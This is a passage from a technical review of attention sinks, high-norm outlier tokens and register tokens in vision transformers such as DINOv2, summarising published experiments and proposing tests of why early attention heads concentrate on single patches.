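That can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have found outliers in OpenAI's own models. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* moved the outliers in one of these models to block the text attacks, and *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* shows them in a large CLIP model. Model size or patch size could matter. So could the measure, since an average over all the patches that attract attention may look flat even if one patch in some images has a very high norm. Without the post's exact checkpoint, there is no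 good reason to prefer one of these explanations.

### What outlier tokens encode

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeated the probes on several architectures. It confirmed the main results for DINOv2-g and found that outliers also occur in smaller models. OpenCLIP-B had about as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, or more. The table shows the accuracy of two of the probes. Swin and PVT are hierarchical ViTs, which reduce the resolution of the patch grid in stages.

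| Model | Position: ordinary tokens | Position: outliers | ImageNet class: ordinary tokens | ImageNet class: outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2-g | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT-III-M | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

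The finding about global information is well supported in the standard ViTs. In DINOv2-g, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT-III-M, outliers are 10 to 18 points better than ordinary tokens at predicting the image's class. DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers, shows almost no difference, as expected.

The loss of position information is less general. It is large in DINOv2-g, but in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT-III-M the probe could barely find the exact position of any token, so it could show little loss for outliers. Pixel reconstruction gives clearer results, with larger errors for outliers in all four standard ViTs. In PVT-b2, the outliers encode their position perfectly but predict the class less well than ordinary tokens do. The researchers attribute this to PVT's convolutions, which preserve the layout of the image. Outliers therefore can't be described as global memory in every architecture.

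In these probes, an outlier is any token in the top 2% by norm for its model. This rule always selects some tokens, even in models like DINOv2-S that have no separate group of high-norm tokens.

The same problem affects a recent study of what outliers contain. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. They trained one on outlier tokens from DINOv2-S and another on register tokens from a version with registers. An image-description model then labelled each feature from the patches where it was most active. Register features tended to represent objects and other high-level concepts, while outlier features represented texture and background. The researchers propose that outliers act as a "texture sink".

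The labels could describe only where outliers are, so they don't necessarily contradict the finding that outliers hold little information about their own pixels. If outliers usually lie on plain background, the patches that activate their features will show plain background, whatever the tokens contain. Varma and colleagues obtained similar groupings after projecting the activations into CLIP's feature space, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

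To test how much the features matter to the model, they also removed some of them. Removing the five most active outlier features reduced the similarity between the original and altered patch representations by only 0.31%, whereas removing five register features reduced it by 48.17%. The first figure fits the view that the rest of the network retrieves little from outliers. However, it is weak evidence about large models, because the experiment used only layer 8 of DINOv2-S and selected the top 2.37% of patches by norm. Others found no outliers at the output of models this size.

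The figure for registers also needs caution, because removing the five least active features instead of the five most active reduced the similarity by almost as much, 47.05%. The paper says its autoencoders have exactly six active features per token. If that applied here and the researchers counted only active features, the two sets would share four of their five features. The large drop could then come from damaging the registers in general, not from removing particular concepts. Varma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from another test, in which replacing one register with its average had almost no effect but replacing a second caused a sudden drop of about half.

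### When outliers appear

A ViT computes its layers in order, so an outlier that forms in layer 6 can't attract attention in layer 1. In every model for which researchers have located the onset, outliers appear, or patches start to attract attention from all tokens, only after several layers. Layer numbers count from 0, except possibly the approximate number for DINOv2-g.

| Model | Total layers | Layer of onset | What changes there | Source |
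| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 12 | 6 | Patch norms jump after the MLP | *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* |
| DINOv2, apparently ViT-B | 12 | 8 | Corner norms jump after the MLP | *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 24 | 11 | A few patches attract attention from all tokens | *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 24 | 17 | Patch norms jump after the MLP | *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* |
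| DINOv2-g/14 | 40 | About 15 | Outlier norms separate from the rest | Darcet and colleagues |

Early attention may help produce the later outliers. In the blog post's DINOv2 model, the corner patches had ordinary norms of 7.78 after layer 7, and the layer 8 MLP raised them to 407. But blocking attention at these positions in layers 0 to 3 removed 98% of the later increase. (The post's summary table gives a drop of 80% for blocking attention, without specifying the layers.) Over layers 2 to 8, attention made the four corner tokens more similar to one another, until the MLP could detect their shared direction.

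A defender of the register explanation could therefore reply that early heads might attend to a few patches because they learned during training to prepare those patches for later use as storage. This would explain why the corner patches attend to one another, but not why most other patches also attend to the corner, since those patches only read from it.

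## What registers do to attention when they are added

If a ViT repurposes patches because it lacks spare tokens, then adding spare tokens should stop it from doing so. Researchers have tried this by training models with registers and by adding a register to an already trained model. Both methods remove the outliers from the patches. The effect on attention depends on the layer and the size of the model, and researchers have studied the early layers least.

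### Training with registers from the start

Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of ViT, each with and without four registers: DeiT-III ViT-B on a large set of labelled images, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on licensed images with captions, and DINOv2 ViT-L on unlabelled images. All three models had patch tokens with extreme norms at the output when trained without registers, and none when trained with them.

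With registers, DINOv2 still produced high-norm tokens, but all of them were registers. Information about the whole image also moved from the outlier patches to the registers. On the dataset of aircraft types, a classifier trained on an outlier patch reached 73.3% accuracy in a model without registers, and one trained on the register of a one-register model reached 71.1%. The scores for [CLS] and ordinary patches hardly changed. Ordinary patches also kept their local information, as a probe identified the position of 66.3% of them without registers and 65.8% with four.

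The table compares performance without registers (the first score in each cell) and with them (the second). The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. The last column gives the percentage of images in which LOST, the object-finding method that first exposed the outliers, located an object correctly.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20K) | Depth error (lower is better) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
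| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Adding registers changed classification and segmentation little. Object discovery improved greatly for DeiT-III and DINOv2, although DINOv2 still fell short of the 61.9 reported for the original DINO. OpenCLIP became slightly worse on all three object-discovery datasets. LOST, the object-discovery method, used OpenCLIP's value vectors. The model's value matrix already filters out whatever makes the outliers unusual, so the registers had little left to remove.

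*Vision Transformers Need Registers* compares DINOv2 ViT-L/14 models trained with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps. It also brought most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation, while ImageNet accuracy continued to rise with more registers.

One register can replace all the outlier patches in an image, which suggests that the outliers largely duplicate one another. If each outlier were a separate memory slot, a model with one register might be expected to keep using patches for the rest. This doesn't prove duplication, because a register in this model has 1,024 numbers and might have room for everything the outliers stored.

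*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* checked these claims on the official DINOv2 models, which are available with and without registers. It did not train any register models. With registers, the giant model's last-layer attention maps were clean. ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher with registers at every model size, by 0.50 points for small, 0.38 for base, 0.68 for large and 0.39 for giant.

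The paper takes this as confirmation that registers do no harm, which seems right. But the small and base models gained about as much as the others, even though the paper found no outliers at their output, so removing outliers can't be the whole reason for the gain. Some of the gain could be chance, since the models with and without registers were trained separately.

The paper also tested whether registers hold useful information missing from the usual outputs. Adding the four registers to the input of classifiers trained on [CLS] and the average patch token lowered accuracy from 82.28% to 82.12% in the small model and from 85.07% to 84.92% in the base model, and raised it by only 0.12 points in the large one. For classification, the registers seem to duplicate information already available elsewhere.

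### Adding a register to a finished model

Retraining a large ViT takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* avoids this by moving the outliers to an extra token at inference. The researchers add a vector of zeros to the input as an extra token, copy each register neuron's highest activation to it, and set that neuron to zero at every other token. They used the same method to move an outlier to a chosen patch.

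The weights stay the same. The MLPs still produce the long vector that creates an outlier, but they now add it to the extra token, called a test-time register.

The table compares three versions of DINOv2 ViT-L/14. The last two rows measure how well the [CLS] attention map in the last layer separates the object from the background.

| Measure | No registers | Four trained registers | One test-time register |
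| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation (ADE20K) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery (VOC 2007) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Attention map: overlap with object | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Attention map: correct pixels | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 |

The test-time register provides about 90% of the improvement in object discovery, even though the model never learned to use an extra token. Most of the benefit for this task therefore seems to come from keeping outliers off the patches. In OpenCLIP, object discovery barely changed, from 30.8 to 30.9, and trained registers had a similarly small effect.

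An attention map that looks cleaner doesn't necessarily outline the object better. With trained registers, the map overlapped less with the object than it did without registers, although it classified more pixels correctly.

The researchers also added a test-time register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model. Outlier patches had been drawing the language model's attention to irrelevant parts of the image, and the register stopped this. The average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The language model didn't receive the register, so it lost access to any information that only the outliers contained, but these benchmarks evidently didn't require that information.

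Test-time registers can't show whether early sparse heads would use a spare token. In the first layer, attention comes before any MLP, so editing MLP neurons cannot affect it, and the only change is the extra token. That token's key is the same for every image, but the heads were not trained to attend to it. If a first-layer head still favoured a patch after this edit, that would not be evidence against the register explanation.

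### Sinks on the registers

Fesser and colleagues examined a version of DINOv2-G trained with four registers. The registers absorbed most of the attention that would otherwise have gone to sinks on patches or [CLS]. A heat map that omits the register columns can therefore look clean but be misleading, just as one that omits [CLS] can, because the vertical stripes have only moved to the omitted columns.

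In the early layers of DINOv2-G without registers, [CLS] is the main attention sink. If registers take its place, attention moves from one token that doesn't represent an image patch to another. This would support the idea that registers readily attract attention, but it wouldn't show that they can replace a patch when an early head attends more to that patch than to [CLS].

Both no-op and broadcast sinks occur on the registers, and most are no-ops. The same register could serve both purposes, because each head has its own value matrix. Fesser and colleagues conclude that registers relocate sinks without removing the computation behind them, and their measurements support this.

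The registers do not receive equal attention. In *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, Parodi describes experiments on small versions of DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, from a 2026 workshop paper written with Melanie Segado. In DINOv2 with registers, [CLS] gave 17.9% of its attention to the four registers, including 16.1 percentage points to the second. In DINOv3, it gave them 29.1%, including 21.1 points to the first.

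Parodi suggests that the second register in DINOv2 took over the role of the outliers, because the patches most similar to it were dark borders and shadows. The cosine similarity was only about 0.20, so this is weak evidence. But setting that register to zero reduced classification accuracy by 4.9 points, while zeroing any one of the other three reduced it by less than 0.2 points.

When Parodi zeroed all four registers, accuracy fell by 18.9 points, far more than the 5.2-point sum of the losses from zeroing each one alone. The registers can apparently substitute for one another to some extent. Varma and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced registers with their averages, although the sudden drop came after they had replaced only two.

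### Do the registers need to hold information about the image?

In DINOv3, zeroing all the registers reduced classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4% and the segmentation score from 78.5 to 47.6. Zeroing four random patches had a negligible effect. This might suggest that the registers store essential information about the image.

But zeroing a register does more than erase its contents. The token still takes part in attention, with a key and a value that may never have occurred in training. If the new key attracts less attention, the weight that the register used to receive goes to other tokens, which could degrade the model's output even if the register held nothing useful.

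To separate the two effects, Parodi replaced each register with its average over 5,000 images, which removes information about the particular image but leaves a normal target for attention. Classification accuracy fell by only 0.3 points in DINOv2 with registers and rose by 0.1 points in DINOv3. These small models apparently need the registers as attention targets but can classify images without their image-specific contents.

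This agrees with the earlier OpenCLIP experiment, in which a constant key and value restored the accuracy lost by disabling the register neurons. Parodi's post reports the averaging test only for classification, so segmentation might still depend on the registers' contents. The post also describes the intervention as zeroing token outputs at the final layer. Zeroing a register after the last attention step could not change [CLS], so the intervention must have come earlier, but the post doesn't specify where.

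Registers can also take over from [CLS]. In DINOv2 without registers, zeroing [CLS] reduced accuracy at matching points between images from 72.0% to 56.1%. With registers, zeroing it reduced accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.3%. The patches had relied on [CLS] when no other spare token was available, which fits the view that [CLS] acts as a kind of register even without added registers.

### Why a cleaner map can be less faithful

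Large models seem to depend more on what their registers contain. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied the last attention layer of four DINOv2 models with registers. They divided what [CLS] receives there into two parts:

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

An attention map shows only the weights $a_i$ in the first sum, so even a clean map can't explain the result if that sum contributes little to the total.

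The contributions of the registers and the patches were measured by setting the attention to one or the other to zero. The result was compared with the full output using centered kernel alignment, a score that is high if two sets of vectors place the same images close together. In the small and base models, the patch part alone almost reproduced the full output. In the giant model, the register part matched the full output better than the patch part did.

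A classifier trained on the full output, using one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, was tested on outputs made from only the patches or only the registers. With only the patches, accuracy was poor in the large and giant models, so their last layer does not get most of its class information from the patches.

For one image in the giant model, the patch part and the total attention output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092, so they pointed in unrelated directions. A researcher who used the clean map for that image to explain the model's representation would have been looking at the wrong tokens. Not every image gave such an extreme result.

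In the same model, the vector of the highest-norm register entering the last layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. At first sight, this suggests that registers cannot contain much about the image. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann had earlier concluded from similar measurements that high-norm tokens don't depend on the image.

Lappe and Giese explain the high similarity by a few dimensions with extremely large values. Suppose a register consists of a fixed vector of length 100 and an image-specific vector of length 3.3, perpendicular to the fixed one and to its counterparts in other images. The cosine similarity between two images is then

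$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 3.3^2} \approx 0.9989$$

The small part of a register's residual vector that varies may still matter. LayerNorm shrinks the extreme dimensions, and the value matrix can discard them and pass on the rest. High cosine similarity between a register's residual vectors is therefore poor evidence that heads receive the same information from it every time.

Differences in model size could explain why these results seem to conflict with the averaging test. Parodi used small models and reports that the main zeroing results also hold in base models. At these sizes, Lappe and Giese found that [CLS] still draws mainly on patches. Replacing the giant model's registers with their averages would better test whether the model depends on their contents. A sharp drop in accuracy would support the storage half of the register explanation, at least for the last layer of very large models.

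Removing the registers might not make the giant model's maps faithful. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, the [CLS] vector in the residual stream was nearly finished before the last layer. The information that the last layer collected from the patches corrected this vector only slightly, so a map of that layer would explain only the correction. In the three smaller models, the last layer changed [CLS] much more.

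Lappe and Giese would therefore remove the registers and also the [CLS] token in the hidden layers. This would make it harder for the model to bypass the patches, but outliers could return. To prevent this, Lappe and Giese suggest training patch tokens to resemble their neighbours. It is still unknown whether such a model would match current ones on whole-image tasks.

### Giving heads an off switch

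If many sinks exist because idle heads need somewhere to put their attention, a way to switch heads off should reduce the need for spare tokens. Gated attention provides one. It multiplies each number in a head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{o}_i = o_i \odot \sigma(W_g h_i + b_g)$$

Here $h_i$ is the token vector after LayerNorm, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. When the factors are close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

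Fesser and colleagues compared gates with registers in ViT-L models that they trained with LeJEPA, a method that needs no labels. They trained three models of each kind for 100 epochs. ImageNet accuracy was about 69% for all of them, but segmentation differed:

| Model | ADE20K | VOC 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.166 | 0.438 |
| Four registers | 0.187 | 0.499 |
| Gates | 0.186 | 0.480 |
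| Gates and registers | 0.200 | 0.522 |

The gates add no tokens for storing information, yet they improved results on ADE20K about as much as the registers did. Much of the benefit of registers for patch features therefore doesn't have to come from extra storage. The gates helped less on VOC 2012, and combining gates and registers worked better than either alone on both datasets, so the two can't be doing exactly the same thing.

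The researchers did not publish sink counts for these models. They counted sinks in the ViT-L without registers described earlier, which serves as the baseline here, and in three variants of it. Two of the variants had a global pathway like the one in the toy broadcast experiment. In each layer, the pathway forms a weighted average $g$ of all the tokens and returns it to each of them:

$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W_1 h_j, \qquad x_i' = x_i + o_i + \gamma_i W_2\, g$$

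The weights $\pi_j$ sum to 1 and are the same for every receiving token. The factor $\gamma_i$ controls how much of the signal reaches token $i$. Because $g$ isn't a token, no head can attend to it.

As in the toy experiment, the researchers also added a penalty during training to discourage broadcasting through attention. It is based on the fraction of the attention update that all tokens share:

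$$\frac{\|\bar{o}\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|o_i\|^2}$$

where $\bar{o}$ is the average update over the $n$ tokens. A fraction of 1 means that every token receives the same vector. The penalty applied to every layer except the first.

| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | All sinks per image | ADE20K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.212 |
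| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 0.216 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.181 |
| Gates, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.217 |

No-op sinks disappeared in the gated model, as the no-op account predicts. The large increase in broadcast sinks is more surprising. Fesser and colleagues conclude that gating shifted shared computation towards broadcast sinks, and that the global pathway then took over much of that computation.

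The result could also come from how the sinks were counted. Sinks were classified as no-op or broadcast by the length of their value vectors, which the gate doesn't change. In a gated model, an idle head doesn't need a sink with a small value vector, because the gate can suppress the head's output afterwards. A sink with a larger value vector would then count as broadcast even though the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Measuring each head's output after the gate would show how many of the 3.80 sinks really broadcast.

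The drop in no-op sinks also depends on the counting rule. Under the stricter rule, in which every query must give the token at least half its attention, the baseline has hardly any no-op sinks for the gates to remove. Broadcast sinks still increase under this rule, from 0.02 to 1.56.

These four models are also harder to compare than the earlier ones. There is only one of each kind. The two with a global pathway began training with a much larger scaling factor on the attention and MLP outputs, so the pathway and the penalty may not account for all the differences.

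Having fewer sinks did not make a model better. The model with the pathway and penalty but no gates had the fewest sinks and the worst segmentation score. Its ImageNet accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 60.2% for the baseline. Removing sinks can evidently harm performance if the model loses a computation it still needs.

### How much of this concerns early layers

Most of the evidence that registers clean up attention comes from the end of the network. Darcet and colleagues measured norms at the output and showed attention maps from the last layer. Their only maps of individual heads come from the last layer of a DINOv2-L model without registers, where artifacts appeared in every head but were stronger in some. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and Lappe and Giese also analysed last-layer attention, averaged over heads.

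Parodi measured attention in all 12 layers of the small models, averaging over 200 images. In DINOv3, attention from patches to registers grew gradually from the middle layers onwards and reached 28.7% in the last layer. If early heads used registers heavily, we would expect more attention to them from the start. This is some evidence against the weak version of the register explanation in early layers, at least for this model.

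A layer average can hide the behavior of a single head, so it isn't strong evidence. The small model has six heads per layer. If one of them gave registers 90% of its attention and the others gave them none, the layer average would be only 15%. The post's text gives no figures for the first few layers, so it doesn't rule out such a head.

Parodi also found that registers attracted attention before they held much information about the image's class. Through layer 8 (counting from 0), probes on any token reached less than 6% accuracy in DINOv2 with registers and less than 14% in DINOv3. Accuracy rose steeply in the last two layers. Patches in the middle layers therefore can't have been attending to registers to retrieve a finished classification, but they could have been retrieving something simpler, such as overall brightness or texture, which a class probe might miss.

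The results from Fesser and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since they describe the registers of DINOv2-G as capturing nearly all the attention across layers. Model size may explain part of the difference, and so may the measure. For models without registers, they recorded which token received the most attention, and a token can rank first with a modest share if the rest is spread over hundreds of patches. Their paper plots the register result by layer but gives no numbers in the text.

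None of these studies reports how individual heads in the first third of a register-trained model divide their attention between registers, [CLS] and patches. Fesser and colleagues trained suitable models, three ViT-Ls with registers and three without, but their published sink counts cover only models without registers and exclude the first layer.

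## Experiments that would test the register explanation for early layers

A direct test would compare individual heads in early layers across models that differ only in their registers. Published studies cover parts of this test, but mostly for the last layer or for averages over heads. The test needs careful design because rival explanations often predict the same attention matrix.

### What each explanation predicts

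There are four possible explanations for why a head puts most of its attention on one patch. The patch may hold information about the image that the head retrieves (storage), absorb attention that isn't useful elsewhere (no-op), be at a grid position the head tends to attend to (position), or contain a feature the head responds to, such as a bright edge (content detection).

| Change | Storage | No-op | Position | Content detection |
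| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train with registers | Attention moves to registers | Attention moves to registers | Target stays | Target stays |
| Swap the position embeddings of the target and another patch | Target stays on plain pixels | Target stays on plain pixels | Target moves with the embedding | Target stays with its pixels |
| Shift the image by whole patches | Target follows the plain area | Target follows the plain area | Target keeps its place in the grid | Target follows the content |
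| Zero the target's value vector | Later layers lose information about this image | Almost nothing changes | Depends on what the head passes on | Later layers lose the detected content |
| Train with a gate on each head | Attention stays sparse | Sparse attention declines | Attention stays sparse | Attention stays sparse for queries that need the content |

One head can fit two columns, because the position and content columns describe how a head finds its target, while the storage and no-op columns describe what it gets there. If position embeddings mark the spare patches, as they may for the corner sinks in DINOv2, the storage and no-op predictions for the swap and the shift match those of the position account. Swapping and shifting therefore show which cue the head uses, and only zeroing and gating can distinguish storage from a no-op.

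A researcher can shift an image without leaving a blank strip by cropping two windows from a larger photograph. If the patches are 16 pixels wide and the windows are 32 pixels apart horizontally, 12 of the 14 patch columns contain the same pixels in both crops, shifted by two columns. A shift of 8 pixels would cut every patch differently, so a change in attention could come from the new contents as well as the new position.

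Zeroing a sink's value vector needs a second test, because a head with no influence on the model would also look like a no-op. In the toy no-op model of Fesser and colleagues, zeroing the sink's value vector left the task error at about 0.0187, while replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector raised the error to 0.500. The head could therefore transmit a signal, but its sink normally supplied none. No-op sinks in pretrained ViTs showed the same contrast.

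If zeroing causes damage, the head may be retrieving stored information or broadcasting a fixed vector. Replacing the value vector with its average over many images would cause damage only if the head is retrieving stored information.

The gate must depend on the query token, since a no-op head is idle for some queries and active for others. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* attributes the weak sinks in the image generator DiT to gates that scale the attention output by about −0.004. But these gates apply equally to every token in an image, so they can't switch a head off for only some queries. DiT also performs a different task from the other models, so comparing them is a poor test of the no-op account.

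### Why a move to the registers is ambiguous

The storage and no-op explanations both predict that training with registers will draw attention away from patches. Whether the extra job is to hold information or to hold nothing, a patch token must do it while also representing its own pixels, and a register has no pixels to represent.

Two heads in layer 3 could have identical attention matrices, each giving 90% of every patch query's attention to the same register $r$, but differ in how much the register contributes to their outputs. If an ordinary value vector has length 1, and the register's value vector has length 0.05 in head A and 1 in head B, then the register contributes a vector of length 0.045 to each patch query's output in head A and 0.9 in head B.

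Now replace the register's value vector $v_r$ with the vector $v_r'$ from another image and leave the attention unchanged. The output at token $i$ changes by

$$\Delta o_i = A_{ir}\,(v_r' - v_r)$$

In head A the change can't exceed 0.09, even if the two vectors point in opposite directions. In head B it can reach 1.8, but it is zero if the register has the same value vector for every image, because the head would then be adding a constant. For the register to act as storage, its value vector must be long enough to matter, differ between images, and carry information that later layers use.

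In layer 1, registers don't yet depend on the image, so the test for storage on registers can only begin in layer 2.

### A comparison of public models

DINOv2 is the best model to test first, since its small, base, large and giant versions are all available with and without registers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* could not make this comparison for DINO, DeiT-III or OpenCLIP because it found no versions with registers. DINOv3 has registers, but *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) notes that it also differs from DINOv2 in patch size, position encoding and training method. Comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3 would therefore mix the effect of registers with the effects of those other changes.

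A researcher should fix the following choices before looking at any early head.

- **Layers.** Use the first third of each network: layers 1 to 4 in the small and base models, 1 to 8 in the large one and 1 to 13 in the giant one. These ranges end before outliers appear in the DINOv2 models for which researchers have located the onset. Report layer 1 separately.
- **Images.** Run 2,000 images through both models of a pair, half of them ordinary photographs and half documents, drawings, night scenes and aerial views. Add mirrored and shifted copies. Use the same resolution and the same method of resizing position embeddings, because Darcet and colleagues found that resizing can itself affect where outliers form.
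- **Sparsity.** Find the four tokens that receive the most attention from patch queries in each image. The head is sparse on that image if at least 90% of the patch queries give these four tokens half or more of their attention. It counts as a sparse head if this holds for at least half of the images. Repeat the count with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7.
- **Target.** Label each sparse head by the kind of token that receives most of this attention: patch, [CLS] or register.

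The sparsity rule adapts Fesser and colleagues' single-token rule, because the sinks in DINOv2 can occupy four neighbouring patches. It still captures heads that concentrate their attention on a single token.

The analysis needs a positive control. The last layer of the giant model can serve as one because attention there is already known to move from patches to registers. If the analysis can't detect that shift, a negative result in early layers would be weak evidence against the register explanation.

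Offset heads, which attend a fixed distance from each query, provide a negative control. Registers shouldn't replace the targets of these heads, so a large change in the number of offset heads would suggest that the two models differ for some other reason. Registers would also receive some attention by chance. At 224 pixels, DINOv2 has 256 patches, one class token and four registers, so uniform attention would give the registers about 1.5% in total.

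Parodi and colleagues have done part of this analysis. In the small DINOv2 without registers, attention from [CLS] to itself dominates the early layers. In the version with registers, the share of [CLS] attention that goes to registers reaches about 20% by layer 6. These figures are averaged over heads and cover only the [CLS] query, so they don't show what a sparse early head does for patch queries.

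The missing analysis requires only running existing models, but it can't establish that registers caused a difference, because the two models in each pair were trained separately. If registers had no effect and the four pairs were independent, the model with registers would still have fewer sparse heads in all four pairs about one time in sixteen.

### Why head numbers do not match

It would be tempting to compare head 3 in the model without registers to head 3 in the model with them, but the numbering of heads is arbitrary. The attention step adds together the contributions of its heads:

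$$\mathrm{MSA}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)}\, o_i^{(h)}$$

Here $o_i^{(h)}$ is the output of head $h$ at token $i$, and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream. Swapping all the weights of two heads in a layer leaves this sum unchanged. A layer with twelve heads has 479,001,600 equivalent orderings, and random initialization determines which one a training run produces. One model may also split a function among several heads, or perform it a layer later than another model does.

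Parodi and colleagues found that [CLS] attended most to the second register in the small DINOv2 but to the fourth in the base version, so the most-attended register can differ between model sizes.

The simplest solution is to compare distributions, such as the number of sparse heads of each kind in each layer. This shows whether the totals change but not what happened to a particular kind of head.

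An experimenter can match heads between the two models by function. For each head, they can subtract each row's mean from the patch-to-patch attention scores and average the results over the same images. They can then correlate these tables between the models and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Pre-softmax scores work better than attention weights here because the softmax can make every weight outside the favoured patch too small to compare.

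The matching must exclude the favoured patches, [CLS] and the registers. Otherwise a head that moved its attention to a register would look different from its counterpart, and the method would miss that change. Matching heads between models trained without registers from different seeds gives a baseline for how many heads match.

### Training with different numbers of registers

A stronger test is to train the same model with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers, using the same data, schedule and recipe. Darcet and colleagues tested these register counts but did not report how individual early heads behaved. Each setting needs several seeds, because heads from the same training run are not independent observations.

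Three runs at zero registers and three at four can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value from a permutation test is 5%. Five runs in each group would lower it to about 0.4%. A sensible plan would use five seeds each for zero and four registers and three seeds for each of the other settings, for a total of 22 runs. Fesser and colleagues needed roughly 300 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s to train one ViT-L for 100 epochs, so the plan would take about 6,600 GPU-hours with their recipe.

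Their recipe may not be suitable, though, because sinks on patches were rare in the ViT-L they trained without registers. If sparse patch heads are just as rare in its early layers, registers would have almost nothing to replace. A pilot run without registers should first confirm that the recipe produces both sparse patch heads in early layers and outliers in later ones.

The registers have to be present from the start of training. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot-control model whose developers added eight registers to each camera's SigLIP encoder partway through training. Early in the next training run, the outlier patches were the same and the registers had barely changed. A short trial like this could wrongly suggest that heads don't need registers, when the old solution may simply persist in the weights.

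The developers then initialised the registers with the position embeddings of the patches with the strongest sinks, and gave those patches averaged embeddings. Afterwards, the attention maps followed objects and the robot's grippers. This supports the idea that SigLIP's heads attend to sinks based on position, and that a register can replace a sink patch if it has the same position embedding. But the developers had also added other kinds of spare tokens and sinks, so the improvement may not be due to the registers alone.

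Two restricted kinds of extra token would help separate storage from other uses. A constant token has a learned key and value in each head, but it never receives information from the image. A null token has only a learned key, and its value vector is always zero. If a query gives the null token a score of $s_{i0}$, the head's output is

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij})\,v_j}{\exp(s_{i0}) + \sum_j \exp(s_{ij})}$$

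A high $s_{i0}$ therefore shrinks the output towards zero. If null tokens absorb as much early attention as full registers, the heads need only a way to shrink their output. If constant tokens are required, the heads need a fixed vector but no memory. The storage explanation gains support only if full registers are required. Some models already use similar devices. The robot-control model includes a sink with a learned value in every attention layer, while OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss uses a sink that discards the attention it receives.

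Researchers could also use training checkpoints to compare when the sparse early heads and the outliers appear. Darcet and colleagues saw outliers only after the first third of training, so the researchers should save the model often before that point, for example after epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30, and every five epochs afterwards. At each checkpoint, they should count the sparse early heads and measure the patch norms in every layer. They could define the onset of each measure as the first checkpoint from which it stays above half its final value.

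If sparse early heads appear well before outliers during training, outliers can't have caused them. The reverse order would fit the idea that early heads learn to prepare patches for later use as storage, but wouldn't prove it, because something else that changes during training could cause both.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) followed this approach in language models. The researchers trained a standard and a gated model with the Pythia-410M architecture and tracked in every layer the attention that the first token received and the relative size of its hidden vector. Attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers of the standard model but stayed much lower in the gated one. The same experiment in a ViT would require finding each head's target again at every checkpoint, since the target may not be the first token. Varma and colleagues leave open when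 in training ViTs start routing information into registers and outliers.

### What a small Prisma model can show

Small models need little compute, which makes it practical to run dozens of seeds. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released toy ViTs with one to four layers, trained on ImageNet and saved at several points in training. Some have MLPs and others have only attention. The Prisma library can record and change their activations while they run.

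A one-layer model is too small to answer questions about patch queries. If the classifier uses only [CLS], the outputs of patch queries in the last layer never reach it, so a stripe in those rows would have no function and would arise only because patches share their query matrix with [CLS]. The model needs at least two layers before attention from patches to a spare token could serve a function.

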